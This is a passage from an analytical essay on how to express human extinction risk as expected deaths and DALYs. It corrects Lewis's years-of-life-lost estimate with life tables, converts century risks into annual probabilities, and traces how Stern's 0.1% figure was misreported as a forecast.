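The total in the second row is almost as high as that for the reference case of a 10% risk per century and three times Grilo's estimate for pandemics of all sizes, so the second row and Grilo's estimate can't both describe today's risk. Fits that use only the deadliest years give far lower totals, but they have just two to six data points, which Grilo considered too few to be conclusive.

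The data are weak too. The six deadliest years all fall between 1519 and 1548, when epidemics devastated the Americas. Grilo had no estimate of underreporting for epidemics, so he used one from his work on conflicts. It multiplies the recorded deaths of 1520 by about 16. One reader pointed out that many of the victims had no previous exposure to Old World diseases, and that no such separate population exists today. Another, who had analysed the same records, found that a curve with a cut-off at high death tolls fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events.

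Grilo accepted the point about the Americas. He guessed that the annual probability of extinction from a natural pandemic was below 1 in 10 billion, which is less than one expected death a year. The answer to his title question is therefore "possibly" based on his fitted curves, but very nearly "no" based on his own guess, at least for natural pandemics.

Engineered pathogens have no historical record to which a model could be fitted, so estimates of their risk come from forecasters. Grilo cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100, and the median subject expert gave 1%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these probabilities equal about 11,000 and 1.1 million expected deaths a year, respectively.

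### COVID-19 in the observed figures

An observed entry, unlike an expected one, can change sharply within two years, as the GBD figures for COVID-19 show. In *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators rank causes by age-standardised death rate, the rate a population would have if its age structure matched a fixed standard. COVID-19 fell from first in 2021 to 20th in 2023 on this measure, and from first to 25th by age-standardised YLL. The last column below shows the deaths expected under Madhav and colleagues' model, which uses the 2020 population.

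| Year | Observed deaths, all causes | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 (age-standardised) | Rank of COVID-19 | Expected deaths from new respiratory pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.2 million | – | outside the top 20 | 2.5 million |
| 2021 | 65.9 million | 110.5 | 1st | 2.5 million |
| 2023 | 60.0 million | 9.3 | 20th | 2.5 million |

An expected entry for pandemics avoids two mistakes that people could make when setting priorities from a single year's ranking. The 2019 ranking did not include COVID-19, which was about to overtake heart disease and stroke, and the 2021 ranking might have led people to conclude that pandemics are the world's leading cause of death every year. The expected entry is about the same size as the 2.5 million deaths that the GBD attributes to lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia, in 2023.

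The expected entry changes whenever the estimate behind it changes. Each pandemic adds a data point, and a severe one can persuade researchers that others are more likely than they had thought. Madhav and colleagues fitted a distribution to outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals, and the average outbreak size rose as they added data from later decades, either because the sample was getting better or because outbreaks were getting worse.

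Figures for observed deaths also rely on some modelling, but they estimate deaths that actually happened. Countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated that 14.8 million more people died in those years than expected from past trends. The GBD collaborators also had to reassign to COVID-19 some deaths that countries had recorded under other causes.

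Adding expected pandemic deaths to observed deaths counts the same hazard twice. Suppose a pandemic kills 50 million people once every 20 years. Over 20 years, the annual tables of observed deaths would include those 50 million, and annual expected entries of 2.5 million would add another 50 million, so the combined series would show 100 million pandemic deaths. Grilo's chart has this problem because it sets an expected entry for epidemics beside the actual deaths of 2021, which already included pandemic deaths.

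The observed deaths are enough to describe 2021 itself, but for a table of an average year, it makes more sense to take ordinary causes from a year without a major pandemic and add the expected entry for pandemics. The COVID-19 deaths of 2023 can mostly stay in such a table, because Madhav and colleagues' model stops before a new disease becomes endemic and so leaves out the deaths it goes on to cause.

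A smaller overlap remains even then, because some people who die in a pandemic would soon have died of heart disease or cancer anyway. Deaths from those causes therefore fall in the following years, so a table that adds expected pandemic deaths to ordinary deaths from years without a pandemic slightly overstates the total.

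## Extinction compared with car crashes

In spring 2016, several news sites told their readers that they were more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar et al., 2016) had made the comparison using a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. That figure was an assumption from an economic model, whereas the pandemic estimates rest at least partly on history. As the claim spread, people also confused annual, lifetime and century risks, which must be converted to the same period before they can be compared.

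### A borrowed 0.1%

The 0.1% came from the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that the review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. They repeated this in a full-page pull-quote and added that, if "this estimate" was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

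Robinson Meyer built an article in The Atlantic on 29 April around the comparison. His original text is preserved in *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, a repost on the Lebanese news site Naharnet. Meyer dropped the "if" and wrote that the Stern Review had estimated the risk. He also attributed the risk to climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern's number represented catastrophes in general, such as a meteorite impact.

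A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an estimate. According to Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, the critic was a mathematician, who concluded that the Future of Humanity Institute "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". Within days, the Global Priorities Project published an errata post that accepted the main point and linked to the critique. The project also persuaded The Atlantic to correct its article, but the correction note introduced a new error by giving the annual chance as ".01", which is 1% and ten times too high.

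Stern had used the 0.1% to decide how much weight to give to people in the future. Economists often count future wellbeing for less than present wellbeing, partly because people are impatient. Stern rejected that reason on ethical grounds, but he accepted that future people might never exist because a catastrophe might kill everyone first. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) gives the usual way to write this. Economists multiply the wellbeing at each point in time by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Nobody knows when the term would switch to 0, so its average value in a future year is the chance that humanity lasts until then:

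weight of wellbeing in year t = (1 − 0.001)^t

Wellbeing 100 years from now therefore counts for 90.5% as much as wellbeing today. If the same 0.1% annual risk applied forever, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Anyone using 0.1% as a forecast would have to defend that conclusion, but an economist who needs a reasonable weight for the next century or two can ignore it.

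In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman compares the mistake to one from 2004. Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), put assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer model, which gave a toll of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News media reported this as the CDC's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

Sandman thinks the correction did little harm to the original argument, which was that people take precautions against car crashes despite the low odds and should do the same for extinction. He is right that this argument doesn't need the five-times figure. But how much to spend on precautions and how extinction ranks against car crashes both depend on the probability.

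A later forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, still describes the Stern figure as an estimate. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates but left the figure out because Stern hadn't meant it as an estimate. The eight forecasts of total risk that Aird converted to annual probabilities have a median of 0.19%, so Stern's assumption of 0.1% is lower than most of them. These forecasts are weak support for Stern's figure, because many of the forecasters had seen one another's numbers and some were forecasting the collapse of civilisation rather than extinction.

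### Where "five times" came from

Meyer gave an American's risk of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 0.0106%. Over a life of 79 years, the chance of dying in a crash is one minus the chance of avoiding it every year:

1 − (1 − 1/9,395)^79 ≈ 0.84%, or about 1 in 120

Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, an article for Fortune, printed 1 in 120 as 1.2%, which would be 1 in 83.

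The American risk is similar today. The National Safety Council's *NSC Projects 12% Decrease in U.S. Traffic Fatalities in 2025* (2026) puts crash deaths in 2025 at 37,810, or roughly 1 in 9,000 people. In 2024, when deaths were higher, the Council gave the lifetime odds of dying in a crash as 1 in 101.

These American figures give a ratio of about nine, not five. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% is 9.4 times the annual crash risk of 1 in 9,395. Over 79 years, the 0.1% compounds to 7.6%, about nine times the lifetime crash risk. Sandman rounded the crash risk to 0.01%, got a ratio of ten, and took "more than five times" as a sign that the researchers were careful not to overstate their case.

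A more likely explanation is that they used the worldwide crash risk, since they wrote about "a typical person" and Meyer changed this to "the average American". The asteroid committee's table gives 1.2 million traffic deaths a year worldwide. Among the 6.8 billion people alive in 2010, that is a risk of 0.0176% a year, and the 0.1% extinction risk is 5.7 times as high. Roads are more dangerous in most of the world than in the United States, so the same extinction risk is smaller relative to the worldwide crash risk.

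The ratio can also come out too high. Geier compared the 9.5% chance of extinction in a century with the 1 in 120 lifetime odds of dying in a crash, which suggests a ratio of about 11. But the extinction risk covers 100 years and the crash risk only about 79. When both risks cover the same period, its length matters less, because compounding changes the ratio only slightly.

In *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, an article for the news site Newser, Harthorne (2016) defined a human extinction event as one that affects at least 10% of the population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used a 10% death toll as their threshold for a global catastrophe, but the 0.1% figure was for the death of everyone. An event that kills a tenth of humanity is surely more likely than extinction, but a typical person would have a 90% chance of surviving such an event. Its annual probability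 therefore has to be multiplied by 0.1 for comparison with the risk of dying in a car crash.

The history in Meyer's article allows a rough version of this calculation. Only two known events in the past 2,000 years killed at least a tenth of humanity, the Plague of Justinian in 541–542 and the Black Death in the 1340s. That makes the annual chance 0.1%, the same as Stern's number but for a much smaller disaster. Multiplying by a death toll of 10% gives each person a risk of 0.01% a year, about the same as an American's risk of dying in a car crash. The true historical average is somewhat higher, because both plagues killed more than 10%. The estimate is based on real events, but it uses only two medieval epidemics and leaves out every modern technology.

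### Converting a century's risk into a year's

If the annual probability of extinction is 0.1%, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. To survive a century it has to do so 100 times in a row:

chance of extinction in 100 years = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

Adding a 0.1% annual probability of extinction a hundred times gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can't go extinct in year 60 if it already did in year 20. The error grows with the risk. An annual probability of 1% comes to 63% over a century, but adding gives 100%.

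Most forecasts need the reverse conversion, from a century to a year. Call the century's probability p and assume that the annual probability is the same every year. The chance of surviving the century is 1 − p, and it is also the chance of surviving one year multiplied by itself 100 times. Taking the hundredth root gives the chance of surviving one year, and subtracting that from 1 gives the annual probability:

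annual probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/100)

The simpler method is to divide p by 100. The two give nearly the same answer when p is small:

| Probability over a century (p) | p ÷ 100 | Constant annual probability | How much higher the second figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01005% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.105% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.69% | 38% |

For small risks, the percentage in the last column is about half of p. Forecasters disagree with each other by far more than 5%, so simple division is accurate enough for a forecast of 10% or less, but it is a poor approximation for a forecast of 50%.

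The formula gives the chance of extinction in a particular year if humanity has survived until then. Dividing the century's risk by 100 gives the average chance per year as seen from today, which includes the possibility that humanity will already be gone. With a 10% risk over the century, the chance of extinction as seen from today is 0.105% in the first year but only 0.095% in the hundredth, because there is almost a 10% chance that it will have happened earlier. The average over all 100 years is exactly 0.1%.

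In the reference case, with a 10% risk and a constant population of 8.3 billion, the formula gives 8.7 million expected deaths in the first year. Seen from today, the figure declines to 7.9 million in the hundredth year, so the average is 8.3 million. With a 50% risk, expected deaths fall from 57 million in the first year to 29 million in the hundredth, with an average of 41.5 million.

The first-year figure is the right one for ranking this year's causes of death, because humanity is known to have survived until now. The average is right for spreading the century's total evenly over its years, for example in a long-term budget. But when century averages are compared, the figures for ordinary causes must also be adjusted for the chance that extinction has already happened. A 10% extinction risk lowers the expected number of road deaths over the century by about 5%, because nobody dies in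 car crashes after an extinction. With both totals adjusted, their ratio is the same as in the first year. Comparing 8.3 million extinction deaths with an unadjusted figure for road deaths slightly understates the relative size of the extinction risk.

All of this assumes a constant annual probability, not a risk concentrated in a few decades.

The formula also works for other periods, with the number of years in place of 100. Aird used such conversions to compare forecasts that covered different lengths of time. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. A 30% risk converts to 0.07% a year and 6.9% a century, while dividing 30% by five would give 6%. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. A 50% risk over 97 years converts to 0.71% a year. Rees's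 forecast was about civilisation rather than extinction, so his figure can't be multiplied by the world's population to get expected deaths.

The same arithmetic, applied over a much longer period, can test whether an annual probability is consistent with the past. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 1.6 million at the first rate and about 10% at the second.

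Snyder-Beattie had also worked on the 2016 report. The 0.1% taken from Stern is 14 times the higher of these two limits, and a species facing that risk every year would have had essentially no chance of lasting 200,000 years. If the true risk today is close to 0.1%, almost all of it must come from human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons. We can learn very little about those dangers from the survival record, because they have existed for less than a century.

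### The implied share of all deaths

One way to judge whether a 0.1% annual chance of extinction is high or low is to calculate what share of all expected deaths it implies. The GBD counted 60.0 million deaths from all causes in 2023. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction adds 8.3 million expected deaths, for a total of 68.3 million. Extinction would therefore account for about 12% of the deaths expected this year, or roughly one in eight.

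The table applies this check to a range of century forecasts, using the constant annual probability for each.

| Probability of extinction over a century | Expected deaths this year | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83,000 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 834,000 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 8.7 million | 13% |
| 50% | 57 million | 49% |

A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of extinction this century implies that extinction accounts for nearly as many expected deaths this year as all diseases, injuries and wars combined. Some forecasters might accept that, while others might decide they had chosen 50% only to express great uncertainty.

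The check also helps catch decimal errors. The Atlantic's correction note gave the annual chance of extinction as .01. Taken literally, that would mean 83 million expected deaths a year, more than the number of people who actually die. Read as 0.01%, it would mean 830,000, or 1.4% of all deaths. Both probabilities differ by a factor of ten from the one the note was supposed to correct.

At 0.1% a year, extinction makes up 12% of this year's expected deaths, but the chance that it happens within a 79-year life is 7.6%. The first figure is higher because the world's population is young, so it has few ordinary deaths for its size. If 8.3 billion people all lived for 79 years and their ages were evenly spread, about 105 million would die each year instead of 60 million, and extinction would account for about 7% of expected deaths, close to the lifetime figure.

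Extinction also makes up a much larger share of the risk of death for the young than for the old. For a young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying from ordinary causes in a given year, a 0.1% chance of extinction would double the total risk. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year, it would raise the total only to about 10.1%.

A surprisingly large share doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, and no death records could show whether it is. Forecasters can only use the check to see what their forecast implies and compare that with their other beliefs.

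## Years of life lost if everyone died at once

Converting extinction into DALYs requires the expected deaths and the total number of years that everyone now alive would otherwise have lived. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated that total at 247 billion years. The usual argument for preventing extinction rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Lewis asked how strong the argument would be for someone who cares only about people who already exist, so he added up the years those people would lose and used the total to estimate the average cost of saving one of them, about $9,200.

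His sum takes two lines:

life expectancy of 70.5 − mean age of 38 = 32.5 years lost per person

32.5 years × 7.6 billion people = 247 billion years

Lewis introduced this estimate with the words "very naively". It is too low, and population growth since 2018 explains little of the gap. If everyone died today, the loss would be about 372 billion years of life under current death rates, or about 459 billion under the ideal life table that the GBD uses for diseases.

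A reader commenting on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* described an earlier model with almost the same total as Lewis's. It assumed that 9.8 billion people would be alive in 2050 and that each would lose 25 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, for a total of 245 billion QALYs. The totals are close by coincidence, because the earlier model assumed 2.2 billion more people than Lewis's but 7.5 fewer years lost per person.

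### The world's mean age

The UN's age data imply a mean age of about 34.3, not 38. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reprints the UN's projections for 2026 in five-year bands, from 642 million children under 5 to 672,000 people aged 100 or over. The estimate of 34.3 assumes that everyone is at the midpoint of their band, so children under 5 count as 2.5 years old.

The median age is lower, at 31.1, because ages extend much further above it than below it. The mean is the right average for a sum of years, but the median helps check Lewis's figure. The median was 28.3 in 2015 and 29.6 in 2020, so the mean in 2018 was probably around 33.

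The life expectancy Lewis used was also a little low. The UN now estimates 72.6 years for 2019, before the pandemic, and 73.8 for 2026. Repeating his subtraction with the 2026 figures gives 39.5 years lost per person, or 328 billion years in total.

### Why the subtraction falls short

The main problem is the subtraction itself, and correcting the inputs doesn't fix it. Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone who is born, including babies who die in their first week and teenagers who die in road accidents. People who have reached 40 have already survived those risks, so they can expect to die at an older age than the average newborn.

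Suppose one baby in ten dies at birth and everyone else dies at exactly 80. Life expectancy at birth is then 72. Subtracting 40 from 72 gives a 40-year-old 32 more years, but everyone who reaches 40 in this population has 40 years left.

The same thing happens in the real world on a smaller scale. According to GeoRank's *life expectancy*, which draws on the UN's life tables for 2026, a 30-year-old has 48.0 years left on average and can expect to die at 78. Subtracting 30 from 73.8 gives only 43.8. The error grows with age, and for an 80-year-old the subtraction gives minus six years. Lewis's average includes these negative numbers. With 2026 data, the subtraction gives the 341 million people aged 75 or over a combined loss of minus 2.7 billion years, when they have about 2.7 billion years left.

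*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide published in October 2026, warns against this shortcut. It recommends a life table, which gives the remaining years of life for people who have survived to each age.

Another shortcut is to count only the years lost before a fixed age. According to *Years of life lost*, a German paper on methods, the German government's health database offers 65 and 70 as the fixed age. With a limit of 70, extinction would result in the loss of about 301 billion years of life, or 36 per person. This method avoids negative numbers, but it counts no loss for the 584 million people aged 70 or over.

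### The sum by age

The correct method takes the number of people in each age band, multiplies it by the average years they have left, and adds up the results:

total years lost = sum over all ages of (people at that age × remaining years at that age)

The table below does this with two life tables. The world period life table uses the death rates of 2026. Its remaining life expectancies at birth (73.8 years) and at age 30 (48.0 years) come from the UN. Those at other ages come from a smooth curve of death rates that closely matches both UN figures, so the final average could be wrong by a few tenths of a year.

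The other is the GBD reference life table from the 2019 round. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, reproduces several of its values for remaining life expectancy: 74.07 years at age 15, about 69 at 20, 25.68 at 65, 17.10 at 75, about 13 at 80, 9.99 at 85 and 7.62 at 90. Interpolating between them is safe, because so few people die before 65 at the table's ideal death rates that remaining life expectancy falls by almost exactly one year with each year of age. Extending the same pattern from 15 back to birth gives a newborn about 89 years.

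The calculation used five-year bands, which the table combines into wider ones.

| Age | People (billions) | Years left, period table | Total years lost (billions) | Years left, GBD reference table | Total years lost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2.00 | 69.0 | 138 | 81.4 | 163 |
| 15–29 | 1.90 | 55.2 | 105 | 66.8 | 127 |
| 30–44 | 1.75 | 41.2 | 72 | 51.9 | 91 |
| 45–59 | 1.39 | 27.9 | 39 | 37.5 | 52 |
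| 60–74 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 15 | 24.2 | 22 |
| 75 and over | 0.34 | 7.8 | 3 | 12.5 | 4 |
| **All ages** | **8.30** | **44.8** | **372** | **55.3** | **459** |

If everyone died in 2026, each person would therefore lose an average of 44.8 years of life under current death rates, or 55.3 years by the GBD's standard. Lewis's figure of 32.5 years was more than a quarter too low even against the 44.8-year figure. Of that 12.3-year difference, 3.7 years come from the lower mean age, 3.3 from the higher life expectancy, and 5.3 from using a life table instead of subtracting mean age from life expectancy.

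People under 30 are 47% of the population but would account for 65% of the years of life lost using the period table and 63% using the GBD table. People aged 60 or over are 15% of the population and would account for about 5% or 6%, depending on the table.

Remaining life expectancy at the mean age gives nearly the same answer with less work. At 34.3, the period table gives about 44 years and the GBD table about 55, both within a year of the full sum. This works because remaining life expectancy falls almost linearly across the ages where most people are. Lewis's method therefore needs only a small correction, which is to take the remaining years at the average age from a life table.

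The width of the age groups can substantially affect the total. Madden had deaths in only five groups, one of which ran from 15 to 64, and gave every death the remaining years of life at the top of its group. A death at 20 therefore counted as 25.68 years rather than 69. Madden chose this as a lower bound, and the error is limited for COVID-19, which mostly killed people near the top of that range or above it. An extinction would kill people throughout the range, so the same five groups would give a total of 300 billion years, about a third too low.

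### What the two tables assume

A period life table assumes that today's death rates will never change. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* describes the life expectancy it gives as the remaining life of someone who experiences the current death rate at every later age. A 2026 table therefore applies the 2026 death rate for 70-year-olds to a five-year-old who will turn 70 in 2091. If medicine and living conditions keep improving, the child will live longer than the table predicts.

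Past improvements in life expectancy have been large. At 1950 death rates, a newborn could expect to live 46.4 years. About 92 million babies were born that year, and at that rate about 460 million were born in the five years around it. Of these, 167 million are still alive, now aged 75 to 79, so more than a third have outlived their life expectancy at birth by at least 28 years.

The GBD reference table uses a more optimistic life expectancy, which the Dutch study describes as an aspirational level that all countries might be able to reach. The table also has no upper age limit. *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)*, a study protocol that uses the table, notes that even someone who dies at 100 or older loses some years of life.

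For people alive today, the true loss probably lies between the two totals. The period table leaves out future progress in health, while the reference table gives everyone, starting now, a level of health that no country has yet reached.

The period figure also has a smaller bias in the other direction, because it applies one world table to everybody, while children are concentrated in countries where people die younger. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN figures from the French demographic institute, gives a life expectancy of 64.4 years for Africa and 79.6 for Europe. Using a separate table for each region would probably lower the average of 44.8 years by about a year. The GBD figure of 55.3 doesn't have this problem, because the GBD deliberately applies one table to every country.

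### Matching the table to the comparison

The right table depends on the purpose. The Dutch researchers wanted to inform Dutch health policy, so they chose the Dutch period table as the best guide to how many years better policies could save. According to the October 2026 guide, economic evaluations often use local life expectancy in the same way. Lewis was estimating the cost of saving a year of life, so the period total of 372 billion is the better replacement for his 247 billion.

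A comparison between extinction and the GBD's other causes of death must use the figure of 459 billion years of life lost, because the GBD applies its reference table to every death, whether from stroke, malaria or a car crash. Using 44.8 years per death for extinction would understate its toll by 19% relative to the other causes.

One could instead recalculate the diseases with the period table, but that would change the ranking, because the choice of table affects the years lost from old people's deaths proportionally more than those from young people's. At age 80 the reference table gives about 13 remaining years and the period table about 8, so switching to the period table removes more than a third of the years lost, compared with about a sixth at age 20. The GBD's reference table does raise the extinction estimate, as some suspect, but it raises the years lost to diseases that kill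 mostly old people by a larger proportion.

The ideal table has changed over time. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* used the version from the GBD's 2010 round, which gives a newborn 86.02 years, about three fewer than the 2019 version. The blogger who estimated the burden of pandemics also used an older table, which gives 49.58 years left at age 37. The 2019 table gives about 52, which would raise that estimate by around 5%. A revision that added one year at every age would add 8.3 billion years to the total for extinction, or a little under 2%.

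The World Health Organization (WHO) compiles its own ideal life table and publishes its own DALY figures, most recently for 2000 to 2021 in *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024). Comparing extinction with those figures requires recalculating the years of life lost with the WHO's table.

An average like 55.3 years per death applies only to an event that kills people of all ages equally, whichever life table is used. The respiratory pandemics that Madhav and colleagues simulated average about 42 years per death because they kill a disproportionate number of old people. A newborn's death counts as about 89 years, so measuring in years rather than deaths makes extinction look worse compared with heart disease but less bad compared with diseases of infancy. One of Lewis's readers made a similar point about an earlier comparison between preventing extinction and funding the Against Malaria Foundation.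 The comparison counted only lives saved, which was probably unfair to the charity because most of the people it saves are children.

### Illness before death

The 459 billion consists entirely of YLL, and a sudden extinction would add very few years lived with disability (YLD). Suppose that everyone spent a week dying, in a state with a severity weight of 0.5:

8.3 billion people × 7/365 of a year × 0.5 ≈ 80 million YLD

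That is more than half of the GBD's annual total for stroke, but less than 0.02% of the extinction total.

A slower extinction would add more illness but lower the total DALYs, because a year in very poor health counts as a smaller loss than a year not lived. If everyone lived for one more year in very poor health, they would accumulate half a YLD each, or 4.2 billion altogether. Dying a year later would also reduce YLL by about one year each, or roughly 8 billion, so the total would fall by about 4 billion.

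### Gross and net losses

The GBD counts every lost year as a year of full health, although many of those years would have included illness. The reference table gives about 30 lost years for someone who dies at 60, but under current death rates that person would have lived about 21 or 22 more. GeoRank quotes a WHO estimate that a 60-year-old can expect 14 more healthy years, counting time in poor health at less than its full length.

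A net count would include only the healthy years that people would have had. The WHO's healthy life expectancy at birth is 62.1 years, nearly 12 less than the UN's life expectancy. If remaining healthy years fall steadily from 62.1 at birth to 14 at age 60, and then taper off, people alive today have an average of about 35 left. They would therefore lose roughly 290 billion healthy years in an extinction.

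This is 22% less than the period total of 372 billion. Lewis had expected such an adjustment to be modest, pointing out that halving the total would mean giving every survivor a severity weight of 0.5 for the rest of their life, close to the weights for major depression or blindness. An average weight of about 0.22 would explain the difference here.

The net figure is reasonable to calculate, but it shouldn't be used in a GBD ranking. If a woman dies of a stroke at 60, the GBD doesn't subtract the dementia she might have developed at 80 from the burden of stroke. Subtracting future illness only for extinction would reduce its total by more than a third, from 459 billion to 290 billion, without changing the total for any disease.

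Discounting would make an even larger difference. With the 3% annual discount that the GBD used before its 2010 round, the 459 billion years would shrink to about 210 billion, or 26 per person.

Some of Lewis's readers wanted a different kind of net count, based on whether the lost years would have been good. One doubted that the average human life-year is positive, and added that many extinction events would also kill animals, whose lives might be bad on balance. Lewis replied that most people in nearly every country in the World Values Survey call themselves happy. The reader answered that evolution may incline people to overrate their own lives. DALYs can't settle this argument, because they measure only human health and count a healthy year as a full year however happy or unhappy the person is.

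### The loss compared with a year of disease

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* estimates that illness, injury and early death caused 2.80 billion DALYs worldwide in 2023. At that rate, it would take 164 years to reach 459 billion DALYs, or between 149 and 179 years given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ischaemic heart disease, the largest single non-communicable cause, accounts for 193 million DALYs a year and would take about 2,400 years to reach the same total.

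The 459 billion is a one-off loss, so it has to be multiplied by an annual probability before it can stand beside annual figures. In the reference case of a 10% risk over a century, the average is 0.1% a year:

0.1% × 459 billion = 459 million expected DALYs a year

Adding this to the GBD's 2.80 billion makes extinction 14% of all expected DALYs, slightly more than its 12% share of expected deaths. The shares are close because a death by extinction averages 55 DALYs, and the GBD's total for 2023 comes to about 47 for every death that year. Extinction would kill many young people, but some diseases kill infants, and diseases also cause years of disability in people who survive them.

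The whole loss in DALYs would fall in the year of the extinction. The following year's total would be zero because nobody would be left to fall ill or die.

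## Counting people alive now or people alive at the time

The reference case multiplies a century's risk by today's population of 8.3 billion, as if the same people would stay alive, at the same ages, for 100 years. A more realistic average over the century can count either only people alive today or everyone alive when the extinction happens. The two counts are the same for an extinction in 2026 but soon diverge.

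### Only people alive today

Someone who cares only about people who already exist would overstate the loss by multiplying a century's risk by today's population. Suppose a $250 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction this century from 3% to 2.97%. Multiplying the difference by today's 8.3 billion people gives 2.5 million expected lives saved, at about $100,000 each. But if extinction came in 2090, most of today's people would already be dead and the rest would be old, so preventing it would save fewer of them, and fewer years of life for each one.

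The size of the difference depends on how quickly people alive today die. The estimates below start with the UN's age bands for 2026 and the death rates used in the period life table. They assume that people reach a given risk of death one year later in life with each decade that passes, so a 71-year-old in 2036 has the same chance of dying as a 70-year-old today. This is slightly slower than the progress projected in the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, which puts life expectancy at 77.4 years in 2054, 3.6 years more than in 2026. The years of life left at each age come from the GBD reference table.

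| Year | Today's people still alive | Share of today's population | Average years left | Total years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 100% | 55.3 | 459 billion |
| 2051 | 6.5 billion | 78% | 38.5 | 249 billion |
| 2076 | 4.1 billion | 49% | 23.7 | 96 billion |
| 2101 | 1.5 billion | 18% | 10.9 | 16 billion |

Two of these figures can be checked against UN figures. About 134 million babies are born each year. At that rate, about 3.2 billion people will be under 25 in 2051, after subtracting early deaths. The UN projects a population of 9.7 billion for that year, which leaves 6.5 billion who are alive today. For 2076, the estimate implies 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over, the same number the UN expects in the late 2070s.

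The figure for 2101 is the least certain. If death rates stayed at their 2026 level, only 0.9 billion of today's people would still be alive then. The uncertainty hardly affects the DALYs, because the survivors would have few years left.

Over the whole century, an average of about 4.0 billion of today's people are alive, less than half of the 8.3 billion in the reference case. This can be checked by dividing the total number of years they will live by 100, since almost all of them will die within 100 years. At current death rates that total is 372 billion years, which gives an average of 3.7 billion people, and falling death rates raise the average to about 4.0 billion. Using 4.0 billion instead of 8.3 billion roughly doubles the programme's cost per life saved, to $207,000.

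The years of life that today's people stand to lose fall faster than the number of them still alive, because the survivors are also getting older. In an extinction at a random time in the next century, today's people would lose an average of 143 billion years of life, less than a third of the 459 billion they would lose if it happened now. About 60% of that average comes from extinctions in the first 25 years, so the correction is much smaller for a risk concentrated in the early decades.

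Lewis considered one year's spending on one year's risk, so the objection doesn't affect his total of 247 billion years. He pointed out that the same spending ten years later would be worth less to someone who cares only about people alive now, since some of them would have died by then.

Counting only people alive today makes the estimated loss depend on the year of the calculation. In 2026, an extinction in 2051 counts as a loss of 249 billion years. The same method used in 2051 would include everyone alive by then and give about 497 billion. A government that planned this way in 2026 would therefore give the 2051 extinction about half the weight that its successors in 2051 would give it.

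### Everyone alive at the time

Lewis describes another view that avoids this problem by counting everyone who will exist anyway, even if they haven't been born yet. For example, a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still harms the people it eventually kills. On this view, an extinction in 100 years harms everyone alive at that time, but the descendants they would have had don't count.

In the UN's central projection, as given in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, the world's population reaches 9.66 billion in 2050, peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084 and falls to 10.18 billion by 2100. If it then stays at that level until 2126, the average over the century is 9.9 billion, 19% more than today.

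These people will also be older. The world's median age is about 31 now and is projected to be about 36 in 2050 (IPS News) and 42 in 2100 (The Pew Charitable Trusts). *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (US Census Bureau, 2026) describes the same trend, and *Historic first* (Contreras, 2026) reports that people aged 65 or over will make up 20% of the world's population in 2060, up from 8% in 2010.

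Adding the people born since 2026 to the survivors in the previous table gives an estimate of the loss from an extinction at each date. The UN's totals determine their number, and the GBD reference table again gives their remaining years.

| Year of extinction | Population | Share born since 2026 | Average years left | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 0% | 55.3 | 459 billion |
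| 2051 | 9.7 billion | 33% | 51.2 | 497 billion |
| 2076 | 10.2 billion | 60% | 48.2 | 494 billion |
| 2101 | 10.2 billion | 85% | 46.1 | 469 billion |

Population growth and ageing largely offset each other. An extinction in 2101 would kill 23% more people than one today, but each would lose 17% fewer years, so the total loss would be only 2% higher. Over the whole century, the average population is 19% higher than today's and the average loss per death is 12% lower, so the years lost are about 5% higher.

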